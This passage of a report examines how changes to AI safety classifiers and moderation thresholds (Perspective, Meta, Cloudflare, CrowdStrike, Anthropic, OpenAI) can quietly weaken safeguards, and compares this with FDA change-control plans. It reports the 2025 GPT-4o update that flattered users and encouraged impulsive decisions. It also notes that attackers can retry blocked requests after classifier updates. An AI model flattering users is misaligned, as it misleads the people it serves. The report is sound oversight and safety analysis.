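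In the worked example with the threshold reset to 1.5, misses fall from 16 to 10 a day. If the two versions made their mistakes independently, the old version would have caught about 8 of those 10 messages. Yan and colleagues' repeated training produced about 30% of the regressions that independence would predict, and at that ratio two or three of the 10 would be regressions. This is only an indication of scale, because their results come from photographs, which are a poor guide to harmful messages.

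A retrained classifier that corrects nine mistakes but makes three new ones is less clearly an improvement in a filter against deliberate misuse than in a photo album, because someone whose request failed can save it and try again after every update. For example, a later version of Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier could have a lower overall miss rate and still let through the technique that Amazon's researchers reported. An operator can guard against this by keeping every known attack as a permanent test and checking each result separately.

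Newer work finds the same pattern in language models. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared six pairs of older and newer open models on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 29 percentage points. But on one set of programming problems, the newer models failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 problems that the older models had solved, so each update lost at least 8% of them.

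Sheng and Lu also looked for a way to spot regressions without knowing the right answers, as an operator must with live traffic. They measured each signal by the chance that it ranks a regression above another item, where 0.5 is guesswork. On one multiple-choice test, the new model's own confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 among questions that the old model had answered correctly. The score dropped to between 0.59 and 0.63 across all the questions, which an operator without labels would have to include. No other signal worked across all tasks and updates. They tested general-purpose models, not safety classifiers, but their results give an operator little reason to expect that regressions will be easy to spot without labels.

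Researchers can also build a limit on regressions into training. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work on language models that treated an update as an optimisation problem in which the regression rate had to be zero or below a set constant. An operator could use the same limit as an acceptance criterion and set it lower for the most serious harms.

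### Losses that an average hides

Regressions do more damage when they are concentrated in one group. Suppose 90 of the 100 harmful messages in the worked example are in English and 10 are in another language. The old version misses 14 of the English messages and 2 of the others. The retrained version, with its threshold at 1.5, misses 6 in English and 4 in the other language. Total misses fall from 16 to 10, but the miss rate in the second language rises from 20% to 40%, so each harmful message an abuser sends in that language is twice as likely to get through.

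The gains from replacing a classifier vary by language. When OpenAI replaced its moderation model in 2024, it said the improvement was greatest outside English. Another update could hurt the languages this one helped, which tend to have the least training data. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, warns of "catastrophic forgetting" in moderation models, where training on a new policy or threat weakens what a model had learned before. The risk is particularly high when a developer retrains to stop a recent attack, because the new examples all come from a small part of the policy.

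Results can diverge between harm categories in the same way. *DriftGuard* (2026) tracked a toxicity classifier on online comments as the comments changed over time. A measure of drift across the whole stream stayed below its alarm level, while the rate of identity attacks rose by 3.25 percentage points and a measure of the risk of missed toxic comments also rose. The model stayed the same in this study, but an overall figure can hide a loss from retraining just as easily. Operators need separate results for each language and each harm, even though some groups will have few labelled examples.

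### Other components that use the score

Blocking is often only one of several uses of a classifier's score. Berlin gives the example of a single score used to block items at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, raise alerts at 1% and send items for closer inspection at 10%. Yan and colleagues observe that changing a classifier can break the larger system around it, and say this is why companies seldom update such models despite steady progress in research.

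Suppose the service in the worked example also sends any message that scores above 3 to a team that reviews accounts. With the old version, the team received 50 of the 100 harmful messages a day. After retraining, it would receive 42, even if an engineer had reset the blocking threshold to 1.5. The account team's threshold needs to move to 2.5, at which the team would receive about 62. Whoever approves the retraining therefore needs a list of everything that uses the score. In a two-stage system, that list includes the second classifier, which receives only the exchanges that the first stage scores high enough.

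### Silent changes to Perspective

The best-documented case of a classifier changing while people relied on it is Perspective, a free service that scores text for toxicity. Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, launched it in 2017. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and is due to close at the end of 2026. Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time, which was reasonable because slurs and coded language change, but it offered no way to stay on an earlier version and no full record of changes.

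*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by rescoring old text. It used RealToxicityPrompts, about 100,000 sentences from the web that other researchers had scored with Perspective before September 2020 and split into prompts and continuations. When the team rescored the prompts with Perspective in February 2023, the number above 0.5, the usual threshold for "toxic", had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper's text gives 49%). About 10,000 prompts had moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had moved the other way.

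Many of the changes look like improvements. The score for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for a question about developing an internet-connected product fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Several prompts built around crude compound insults rose from below 0.2 to above 0.5. Pozzobon and colleagues didn't measure accuracy against human judgements, so we can't tell from their figures whether the newer model was better overall. Even if it was, the change would have been just as disruptive, because a website that blocked everything above 0.5 would have started blocking only about half as many of these prompts.

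The shift also varied across the attributes that Perspective measures. Scores for threats moved about four times as far as scores for flirtation. A website that used several attributes could not have corrected for the update by adjusting all its thresholds by the same amount.

HELM, a public benchmark, ranked 37 language models on several measures, including how often they produced toxic text. It scored each model's output when the model was added and kept those scores. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved output in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. The toxicity figure changed for 13 models, which shifted 24 places in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd on the same text. A technique for making models less toxic showed a similar jump. Its score for worst-case toxicity improved from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of acceptance at a conference, and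 the team found no announcement that would explain the change.

In such a case, a safety team may make a false before-and-after comparison. If a company measures its chatbot's toxicity in January and again in June, and the classifier changes in between, the June figure can fall even though the chatbot hasn't changed. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers had used Perspective to filter training data in 29 papers and to evaluate language models in 61, so an unannounced retraining could affect the training data, the model and the model's evaluation together.

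Pozzobon and colleagues recommend keeping a fixed control set of texts, scoring it again whenever a new result comes in, and treating all earlier results as out of date if its scores change. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built a public version of this check. They sent encyclopedia text on 421 social issues to OpenAI's moderation service and several chatbots on a repeating schedule. The unannounced changes they report were in the chatbots. For example, GPT-4.1 began refusing much more material related to Israel in August 2025. Outsiders can therefore detect an unannounced change if they started measuring before it happened.

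OpenAI is more open than Jigsaw was about the risk to thresholds. Its current moderation guide still includes the warning about recalibration, but leaves the timing and method to developers. The guide's code samples all request "omni-moderation-latest", which refers to the newest version. OpenAI's *Moderations*, the technical reference for the service, also lists a version with a date in its name, from September 2024. Developers who request the dated version should be able to choose when to change, but they will be screening current traffic with an ageing model and will still have to move if OpenAI retires it.

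### Which changes could qualify?

An operator could object that this standard is too strict. A new pump that meets the design specification is a replacement in kind, and nobody checks that it behaves identically in every respect. If a classifier's specification is a miss rate and a false-alarm rate on a locked test set, a retrained version that matches both would seem to qualify. Teams that retrain every week would also welcome a rule that let them skip the review each time.

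Equal test scores are weaker evidence of equivalence than they seem, especially when the test measures only ranking. OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* reports accuracy for each category as the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well a model ranks harmful items above harmless ones across all thresholds. Subtracting 0.5 from every classifier score in the worked example leaves this area unchanged, because the ranking is the same. But at a threshold of 2, the classifier now lets through 31 harmful messages a day instead of 16.

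A retrained classifier can match the old one's false positive and false negative rates at the threshold in use and still not be a like-for-like replacement. It may fail on items the old version classified correctly, with those errors offset by fixes on other items. It may also perform worse in a language or harm category with few test examples, or be easier to attack. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) distinguishes regressions in accuracy from regressions in robustness, in which an update loses resistance to manipulated inputs. Two versions can agree on every item in an ordinary test set and still differ in how easily an attacker can alter an item to get it through.

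The comparison with the pump fails because engineers can specify which properties of a pump matter, while no one can list every message a classifier should catch, so the test set has to stand in for a specification. Good test results are a reason to approve the update, but not to exempt it from change control, because an exemption is supposed to make that testing unnecessary. A retrained classifier is therefore never a replacement in kind, although strong results could justify a short review.

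A few changes could qualify as like-for-like. The clearest is redeploying identical weights, for example after a server fails, with the same threshold, input preparation and error handling. Error handling matters because a service such as OpenAI's moderation service may return an error instead of scores, and an application that treated a missing score as a pass would let unchecked content through. The model that the classifier guards must also stay the same, especially if the classifier is a linear probe.

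A pure change of scale could also be a like-for-like replacement. If engineers convert every score and every threshold by the same order-preserving rule, each message gets the same decision as before. *Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of classifiers for web attacks, uses this property. Its rules for passing requests to a second model depend only on the order of the scores, so recalibration did not change their decisions except where it reduced a model's scores to a constant. Engineers would still have to find and convert every threshold in every component.

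Moving the same weights to different hardware, or storing them at lower numerical precision to save money, may not be a like-for-like replacement, because small rounding differences can move a score near the threshold to the other side. An operator can check by running a large file of saved inputs, including known attacks and messages that scored near each threshold, through both versions and comparing the decisions one by one. If any decision differs, the change needs a review.

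## What happened when deployed filters and thresholds were changed?

Companies seldom publish their reviews of filter changes. Most of what outsiders know comes from changes that failed in public or that a company chose to announce. A few of these cases are documented well enough to compare with management of change on what the company changed, who approved it, what they tested, what happened afterward and how they reversed it.

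### Meta lowers its thresholds, October 2023

After the Hamas-led attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, lowered its thresholds for hiding comments and removing posts. Meta normally hid a comment as hateful only when its systems were 80% certain that it broke the rules, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that US senator Elizabeth Warren cited in a letter to the company that December. The Journal reported that Meta cut this figure to 40% across much of the Middle East, and soon afterwards to 25% for users in the Palestinian territories.

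The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews and can overrule Meta's decisions on particular posts, disclosed the change to the removal thresholds. It reported that Meta had lowered the confidence needed to remove violent and graphic content, hate speech, incitement and bullying for posts from Israel and Gaza in every language, but it gave no figures.

Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* summarises Meta's reasons for the comment thresholds. Comments had risen five- to tenfold after the attack. The 40% threshold produced good results in Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt, but violent comments continued to come from the Palestinian areas. A spokesperson said that more comments from there broke the rules, so Meta needed a lower threshold to match its results elsewhere. Meta therefore used unequal thresholds to try to equalise how much harmful material remained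 visible.

That choice harms people who write harmless comments. If the scores were calibrated, three in four comments scoring exactly 25% would be harmless, compared with one in five at 80%. The scores were probably less reliable than that, because the systems performed poorly on Hebrew and the Palestinian dialect of Arabic. The Intercept (2023) reported that, before the war, an audit commissioned by Meta had already found its policy on dangerous organisations more likely to affect Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users, partly "in error".

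Meta told a United Nations working group that its human rights team takes part in the crisis response process, and that the company tries to keep crisis measures time limited and proportionate. In *Israel/OPT*, a BBC investigation, Nour, Tidy and Farag (2024) describe leaked internal messages in which an engineer worried that stricter moderation of Palestinians' Instagram comments could be "introducing a new bias into the system". Meta confirmed the measure and said that a spike in hateful content had made it necessary. In a management-of-change review, the approver would have had to address the engineer's objection before the change went live.

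The cut to 40% also served as a rough trial, since Meta looked at the results by country before going to 25%. Meta reported how much violating content remained, but not how many harmless comments the filter hid.

The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision concerns a video that an Instagram user posted in the second week of November. It showed dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near a hospital in Gaza City. A classifier removed the video, and the system automatically rejected the user's appeal because the classifier indicated "a high confidence level". No person reviewed the removal or the appeal. After the Board selected the case, Meta restored the video behind a warning screen. Meta said that it couldn't tell whether the video showed visible internal organs, which its rules prohibited, and that the post should have stayed up even if it did, because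 the user was raising awareness.

The Board thought the lower threshold might have contributed to the mistake. But the video scored high at the appeal, so it could have been removed under the old threshold too. The case is better evidence of a problem with appeals. If a classifier's score also decides the appeal, the appeal can't correct the classifier's mistakes, and a lower threshold leads to more mistaken removals that go uncorrected.

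Evidence about the wider effect is harder to interpret. Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed 1,050 cases of online censorship from over 60 countries and cautioned that they might not be representative. The BBC team compared Facebook engagement in the year before the attack with the year after. Engagement fell by 77% for 20 Palestinian news organisations, but rose by nearly 37% for 20 Israeli ones and by almost 100% for 30 Arabic-language outlets elsewhere. Meta had changed other things in the same weeks, including how it recommended content, so these figures can't isolate the effect of any threshold.

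To soften the effect of wrong removals, Meta did not apply the usual account penalties when its systems removed copies of videos that staff had already judged to break the rules. The Board called such measures helpful but insufficient.

Meta described the lower thresholds as temporary, but on 11 December, 65 days after the attack, it still hadn't restored them. The Board observed that circumstances had changed by then. In October, terrorists had been broadcasting their own atrocities, while in November the disputed material included reports from a territory that journalists could barely enter. A year later Meta told the BBC that it had reversed the measures, but didn't say when. OSHA's advice to set and monitor a time limit for temporary changes is meant for cases like this, where a setting stays in place after the emergency that justified it has ended. In a later opinion the Board asked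 Meta to explain publicly how it sets its thresholds, and Meta listed the request as complete in its report for the second half of 2024.

### Meta raises its thresholds, January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would focus its filters, which had scanned for every kind of violation, on illegal and high-severity material. Meta would act on lesser violations only after someone reported them. It would also require "much higher confidence" before its filters took anything down. Zuckerberg acknowledged that, as a result, "we're going to catch less bad stuff".

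The approval therefore came from the top of the company. The Oversight Board objected to the process in *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, published that April. It said that Meta had announced the changes hastily, departing from its regular procedure, and had shared no information about any human rights checks it made beforehand.

Meta later said that mistakes had halved by the first quarter of 2025, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75% since the effort began.

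Such a cut is weak evidence that the filters improved. In the worked example, raising the threshold from 2 to 2.5 cuts false alarms by 73% and nearly doubles the misses, although the classifier is no better. The trade newspaper Social Media Today made the same point about Meta, writing that a company that removes far less content will make fewer mistakes.

In December 2025 Meta began publishing its precision, the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gave averages of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the middle of 2026. Meta didn't give a precision figure for 2024, so readers can't tell how much the higher thresholds improved it.

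Precision also leaves out misses. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers label a sample of the content on which Meta took action. That sample can't include harmful posts that the filters missed. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) defines a related measure, an estimated count of wrong removals, which also leaves out misses.

Meta's closest published measure of the violations it misses is prevalence, its estimate of the share of views that go to violating content. The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook has roughly tripled since the end of 2024.

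| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation of the movement |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | (before the change) |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and workflows for the reviewers who label the samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to its detection technology |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

These figures don't show that the higher thresholds caused the whole rise in prevalence. If reviewers started to label more posts as violent in 2025, measured prevalence would have risen even if the posts had stayed the same. The figures don't rule out an effect of the thresholds either, because a change in labelling can hide a real increase. Separating a real increase from a change in labelling would require a fixed sample of posts labelled under both the old and new procedures.

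Prevalence depends on how much harmful material people post and how many others see it, as well as on how much the filters catch, so it doesn't measure the miss rate. If the filters missed twice as large a share but people posted half as much, prevalence would barely move. Prevalence stayed level in most of Meta's other categories, which is mildly reassuring about what users see but doesn't show that the filters work as well as before.

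Social Media Today also concluded from a 20% drop in Meta's proactive detection of bullying that more users were seeing harmful posts, but the drop alone doesn't show this. Meta had decided to wait for user reports on lesser violations, so its own systems would find a smaller share of them first even if it removed the same total.

Meta has begun replacing the underlying systems more than reversing the change. Its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* describes a phased move to newer AI systems, with testing at each step. One of these, built to find adult sexual solicitation, caught more than twice as much violating content as human reviewers did while making over 60% fewer mistakes. For this change, Meta reported both kinds of error, though only relative to human reviewers.

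The replacement makes later comparisons even harder. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta announced in March that AI tools would help measure prevalence from the next report onwards. In that next report, Meta credited language models used in enforcement with cutting the prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. If similar models both remove posts and help count what remains, any harmful posts that they all miss will look harmless.

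The March report also said that a bug had more than doubled the number of wrong removals for a "very brief period" in late 2025. It didn't name the bug or say how long the period lasted. A brief fault like this can have almost no effect on a quarterly average, and Meta's precision figures would not have shown a brief doubling of misses at all.

### Cloudflare's feature file, November 2025

Meta made its two changes deliberately, but Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, changed a classifier's behaviour by accident. Its Bot Management product uses a machine learning model to score every request by how likely it is to come from a program rather than a person, and website owners use the scores to decide what to block. The harm differs from those a safety classifier looks for, but both systems score an input, compare the score with a threshold and act on the result.

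The model takes its list of features, the traits it uses to assess a request, from a file that Cloudflare regenerates every five minutes and sends to its entire network. In its account of the outage, Cloudflare (2025) explains that at 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, a change engineers made to improve a database's permissions let users see details of tables that had previously been hidden. The query that builds the feature file didn't specify a database, so it began to return duplicate features. The software that loads the file allowed for 200 features, well above the 60 or so in use, but the duplicates took the file past that limit.

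Nobody had proposed a change to the bot classifier, so there was nothing to approve. The engineers released the database permissions change gradually, but each new feature file went rapidly to every machine. Cloudflare has since committed to checking the configuration files it generates as strictly as files from users.

The faulty file made the newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software crash and return error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. On Cloudflare's scale a low score indicates a bot, so customers who blocked bots also blocked large numbers of real visitors. In the worked example, a high score indicates harm, so a score of zero for every message would let through all 100 harmful messages a day and stop complaints about false alarms.

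Releasing the permissions change gradually made the fault harder to find. The query produced a good or a bad file depending on which part of the database ran it, so the network kept recovering and then failing again. Staff suspected an attack, especially because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, happened to go down at the same time. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors reached customers. Staff didn't turn to restoring an earlier version of the file until 13:37, and they had a good file in place across the network at 14:30. The last services recovered at 17:06.

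Outside measurements agree with Cloudflare's account. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services, saw failures from about 11:30 and found that they occurred when the bot-management feature tried to evaluate requests. Its monitoring can confirm the errors that visitors saw but not the zero scores that the older software returned without an error, so Cloudflare is the only source for those.

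### CrowdStrike's detection content, July 2024

The security company CrowdStrike had caused a larger failure sixteen months earlier. Its Falcon software runs deep inside Windows and looks for signs of attack. CrowdStrike updates the program, called the sensor, separately from its "rapid response content", data files that specify new patterns for the sensor to look for. On 19 July 2024, at 04:09 UTC, it released a content file with new patterns for detecting misuse of a Windows feature that lets programs communicate.

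According to CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis, published that August, the new type of pattern had 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. An automated validator checked the file as if all 21 inputs would be supplied, and approved it. Earlier files of the same type had worked since the spring because they accepted any value in the last field, so the sensor never had to read it. The July file was the first to require a particular value there, so the sensor tried to read a 21st input that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

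Microsoft estimated that CrowdStrike's update affected 8.5 million Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes, but a computer that crashed every time it started couldn't reliably download the correction. In many cases someone had to start the machine in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand, so restoring customers' computers took much longer than restoring the previous file in CrowdStrike's distribution system.

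Earlier files had worked for months, but only under conditions that didn't expose the defect, and staff took their success as a reason to trust the next one. The pipe at Flixborough had similarly been used for months without trouble.

### Why the data files escaped the checks on code

Both companies had stricter procedures for changing software than for changing the data it read. CrowdStrike tested new sensor versions at length and let customers stay one or two versions behind. Customers could not delay its content files in the same way, and CrowdStrike did not release the files to a small group first. At Cloudflare, a program generated the feature file automatically, so no engineer submitted a change that a colleague could review.

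Updates were released without individual review mainly for speed. Attackers change their methods quickly, and a detection system that waits a week for new patterns will miss a week of attacks that use them. In its post-mortem, Cloudflare still calls it critical to release the feature file frequently and rapidly. A file generated every five minutes is released about 105,000 times a year, so no company could hold a meeting about each release, and a single failure would not be a good reason to try.

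These incidents are a good argument for automatic checks and for a better definition of what counts as a change. A program can count the features in a file before any server loads it, then load the file on a few servers before the rest. The companies had sorted changes by form, with separate categories for code and data. Under OSHA's test for a replacement in kind, a feature file with too many entries is a change to the barrier, whatever its format.

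Even that rule has limits. Cloudflare's database engineers had no reason to think they were modifying a bot detector, so they would probably have honestly answered "no" on a form asking whether their change affected a safety system. Process safety has the same difficulty with changes that nobody recognises. The engineers could have found out from a list of everything that feeds the classifier, including the databases. Even if that list was incomplete, a check when the software loaded the file would have protected the network.

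ThousandEyes notes that Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December. Cloudflare traced it to a change in its firewall configuration, made 17 days after it had promised to handle configuration more carefully.

### A gate that passed a bad update

Testing before release catches a problem only if someone thought to test for it. OpenAI's update of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is a well-documented example, although GPT-4o is a chatbot model, not a classifier. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April 2025. The update combined several training changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

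In a review published the following week, OpenAI said that its standard evaluations had looked good and that a small trial with live users had favoured the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the release checks included no test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and the company decided to launch based on the evaluation and trial results.

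The new version flattered users and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI adjusted the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, a process that took about 24 hours. It later said that the ratings had probably weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy, and it promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics are good.

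The live trial failed because people tend to like a model that agrees with them, so they rated the flawed model highly. A live trial of a filter would have the same problem. If an operator tested a laxer classifier on live traffic and counted complaints, users who got harmful requests past it would be satisfied and have no reason to complain.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish about changes to safeguards

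When Anthropic announces a change to its misuse classifiers, it usually leads with the error it set out to reduce. When it introduced Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, the company said it had cut false alarms from its classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by a factor of ten since first describing the classifiers, and by half since May. The announcement did not include a miss rate. The biology update of August 2026 followed the same pattern. When Anthropic tightened a cybersecurity classifier that June, it led with the share of attacks blocked.

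These figures don't show how many more misses, if any, each change caused. A higher threshold alone could have produced the tenfold cut, as it could the 85% drop in biology fallbacks, but it would also have caused more misses. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, but the published figure doesn't rule it out.

Companies have a legitimate reason to withhold some results, such as miss rates by topic or attack method, which attackers could use to choose where to try next. That reason is weaker for a single overall figure, and Anthropic's researchers have published such figures for systems under study. Sharma and colleagues tested their first classifiers on 10,000 machine-written attack prompts. The share that succeeded fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them, and they also reported the extra refusals on ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues reported a 0.05% refusal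 rate on real traffic for the newer design and had people attack it for more than 1,700 hours.

Papers like these report both kinds of error, but they don't compare a deployed system before and after an update. The newer design refused less than the original, but the researchers measured refusals on different traffic at different times. The attack tests also differed, since one used human attackers with months of practice and the other used machine-written prompts.

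In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a monitor for biological risks with its o3 and o4-mini models. Testers spent about 1,000 hours collecting unsafe conversations, and in a simulation the monitor caught 98.7% of them, a miss rate of 1.3%. OpenAI acknowledged that the simulation didn't account for people who try new wording after being blocked. Because the monitor was new, the figure doesn't show the effect of changing an existing safeguard. To judge a later update, outsiders would need the old and new versions' results on the same conversations, along with both versions' false-alarm rates.

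### Why the record leans towards loud failures

Operators tended to reverse a change faster when its failure was more visible. CrowdStrike withdrew its file in 78 minutes and Cloudflare replaced its own in about three hours, because computers and websites had stopped working. OpenAI began its rollback after three days, once users had shared enough examples of flattery. Meta kept its lower thresholds for more than two months, but it had chosen them deliberately and was not repairing a fault. A change that only lets more harm through would stop no computers and prompt few complaints, so an operator might take even longer to notice it, or never notice.

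The same bias affects which cases can be studied. Companies disclose changes when an outage forces them to explain what happened, or in announcements where they choose which figures to report. Neither is likely to reveal a retraining that quietly raised the miss rate in one language. Few public cases show a safety classifier becoming weaker, but that is poor evidence that such cases are rare. The failure rate can't be calculated from public cases either, because companies don't publish how many updates they made without trouble.

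The operators' own accounts are most credible where they reflect badly on the company, as when CrowdStrike admitted that its validator had approved the file. Their explanations of causes call for more caution. Cloudflare and CrowdStrike could trace their failures to particular lines of code, and anyone who understands the mechanism can see that it would cause the failure. Meta's explanations for the changes in prevalence have no comparable support. To check them, an outsider would need the samples Meta's reviewers labelled and a record of when each threshold changed.

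## How does the FDA approve changes to AI medical devices in advance?

Companies that make AI medical devices can get permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to update them in advance. The company must submit a plan that lists the changes it intends to make, how it will test each new version against earlier ones, and the results the new version must reach. Operators of safety classifiers seldom publish this kind of before-and-after comparison. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and once it approves them, the company can make the listed changes without asking again.

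### The ordinary rule

An AI device reaches the American market by one of three routes. The maker can get 510(k) clearance by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. De Novo classification is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate, and premarket approval is for the highest-risk devices.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the rules for later changes to a device. The maker of a 510(k) device must file a new submission before making any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or a major change to its intended use. The rule for devices with premarket approval is broader and covers any change that affects safety or effectiveness, with some exceptions. The maker can make lesser changes without a new submission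 but has to document them. OSHA, by contrast, leaves employers to review changes at chemical plants themselves, even the riskiest ones.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same in use. But in *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025) count 53,315 supplemental submissions for the 1,678 devices that had premarket approval by the end of 2024, or about 32 per device. They also note that approval of some AI devices has taken more than a year. At that pace, a company that retrained its model every month would finish twelve versions before it received a decision on the first.

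### Section 515C and the guidance

FDA introduced the predetermined change control plan (PCCP) in a discussion paper in April 2019. Congress wrote the idea into law on 29 December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a change needs no supplement or new 510(k) if it is consistent with a plan that FDA has approved or cleared. FDA may require the plan to include labelling, performance requirements, and a duty to notify if the device doesn't work as intended. In a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA officials pointed out that section 515C applies to every type of device, and that companies can keep making ordinary submissions instead.

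FDA published draft guidance on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) for AI devices in April 2023 and finalised it on 4 December 2024. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) found little difference between the two versions, except that the scope widened from machine learning to all AI. A separate draft covers PCCPs for other devices, and Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists finalising it among FDA's priorities for 2026.

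The current edition of the AI guidance dates from August 2025. FDA's page for this edition doesn't list any changes from the December 2024 text and summarizes the same three-part plan. Two legal summaries also suggest that the substance stayed the same. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) mentions the same three routes to market and a decision flowchart. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* mentions six worked scenarios and the same penalties for departing from a plan. The guidance isn't binding, but the statute and regulations behind it are.

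### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the changed device should reach. FDA asks for a limited number of specific changes that the company can test, so a general promise to keep improving the model would not qualify. The company also says whether people or software will make each change, whether every customer will get the same version, and how often updates will come. FDA is willing to consider fully automatic updates but suggests that the company limit how much they can change the device.

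Changes suitable for a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) include retraining on new data of the same kind, accepting input from new equipment, and improving performance for a group of patients the device already covers. Every change must keep the device within its intended use. In one FDA example, software helps doctors assess skin lesions from photographs. Its maker could use a PCCP to extend the software to new smartphones whose cameras meet a stated specification. It could not use the same plan to switch to heat-sensing cameras that the plan doesn't cover, or to release a version for patients to use on themselves.

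The second part, the modification protocol, describes how the company will make and test the changes. It has four components, each with a counterpart for a safety classifier.

| Component | What the device maker specifies | Counterpart for a safety classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | How it will collect and label data, and keep test cases away from developers | Who labels messages, under which version of the policy, and who can open the locked test set |
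| Retraining | Which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining | New weights in the same architecture, once drift passes a set level |
| Performance evaluation | Measures, acceptance criteria and statistical tests | Limits on the miss rate and false-alarm rate, overall and for each language |
| Update procedures | How it will release the update, inform users and monitor results | Who gets the new version first, and what developers learn about changed scores |

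An acceptance criterion is a test result, set in advance, that an update must reach before release. The company must link each planned change to the tests that apply to it. It must also check performance that the change wasn't meant to affect, much as engineers re-test the unchanged functions of a safety instrumented system.

The FDA asks for comparisons with both the original device and the last modified version. Suppose a device detects 80% of cases when the FDA authorises it, and a first update raises this to 90%. A second update that detected 82% would still beat the original but lose most of the gain. If each update were compared only with the one before, several small losses could add up and leave the device well below the original, which statisticians call bio-creep.

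The protocol should also state what happens when an update fails a test. If the company can't resolve the failure, it records the result and does not implement the change. It may repeat the test if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan. This exception is reasonable if, say, a corrupted file spoiled the test, but it lets the company that wants to release the update decide whether the failure counts.

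In the third part, the impact assessment, the company weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias against some patients. It compares the unmodified device to a version with only that change, then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect.

The worked example of one million messages a day shows why the combined assessment matters. The original classifier lets through 16 harmful messages a day at a threshold of 2. Retraining alone raises this to 21, moving the threshold to 2.5 without retraining raises it to 31, and doing both raises it to 38. An operator with a limit of 35 a day would accept either change by itself, so if different people reviewed the two changes, both might go ahead.

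### Departing from the plan

Before a company with an authorised PCCP releases an update, it has to check that the plan lists the change and that the change followed the protocol's methods and met its standards. If so, the company documents the change and releases the update. If not, the ordinary rule applies, and a listed change that didn't follow the protocol usually needs a new submission.

The FDA interprets the second question strictly. In one of its examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings for patients with a particular condition. The plan lists this change, but the company has to use a different reference standard (the method for deciding the correct answer) from the one in the protocol, so it needs a new submission.

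Releasing an update that departs from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded" under the Act. Selling such a device across state lines is illegal, and FDA can seek a court injunction or seize the product. A company can skip a planned change, or make an ordinary submission for it, without departing from the plan.

A company also cannot easily rewrite the plan after a test goes badly. FDA expects changes to the plan to generally require a new submission, because they could significantly affect safety. FDA cites the plan's title and version number in the letter authorising the device, so an inspector can tell which version applies.

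Section 515C also protects against gradual decline. If a 510(k) submission uses a device with a PCCP as its predicate, the maker must compare the new device with the predicate as it was before any changes under the plan. An updated version can serve as a predicate only after FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

### A patient monitor with too many false alarms

The example in FDA's guidance closest to a safety classifier is a hypothetical program for intensive care units. It reads a patient's heart signal, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when it detects that the patient is becoming dangerously unstable. The maker plans to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms.

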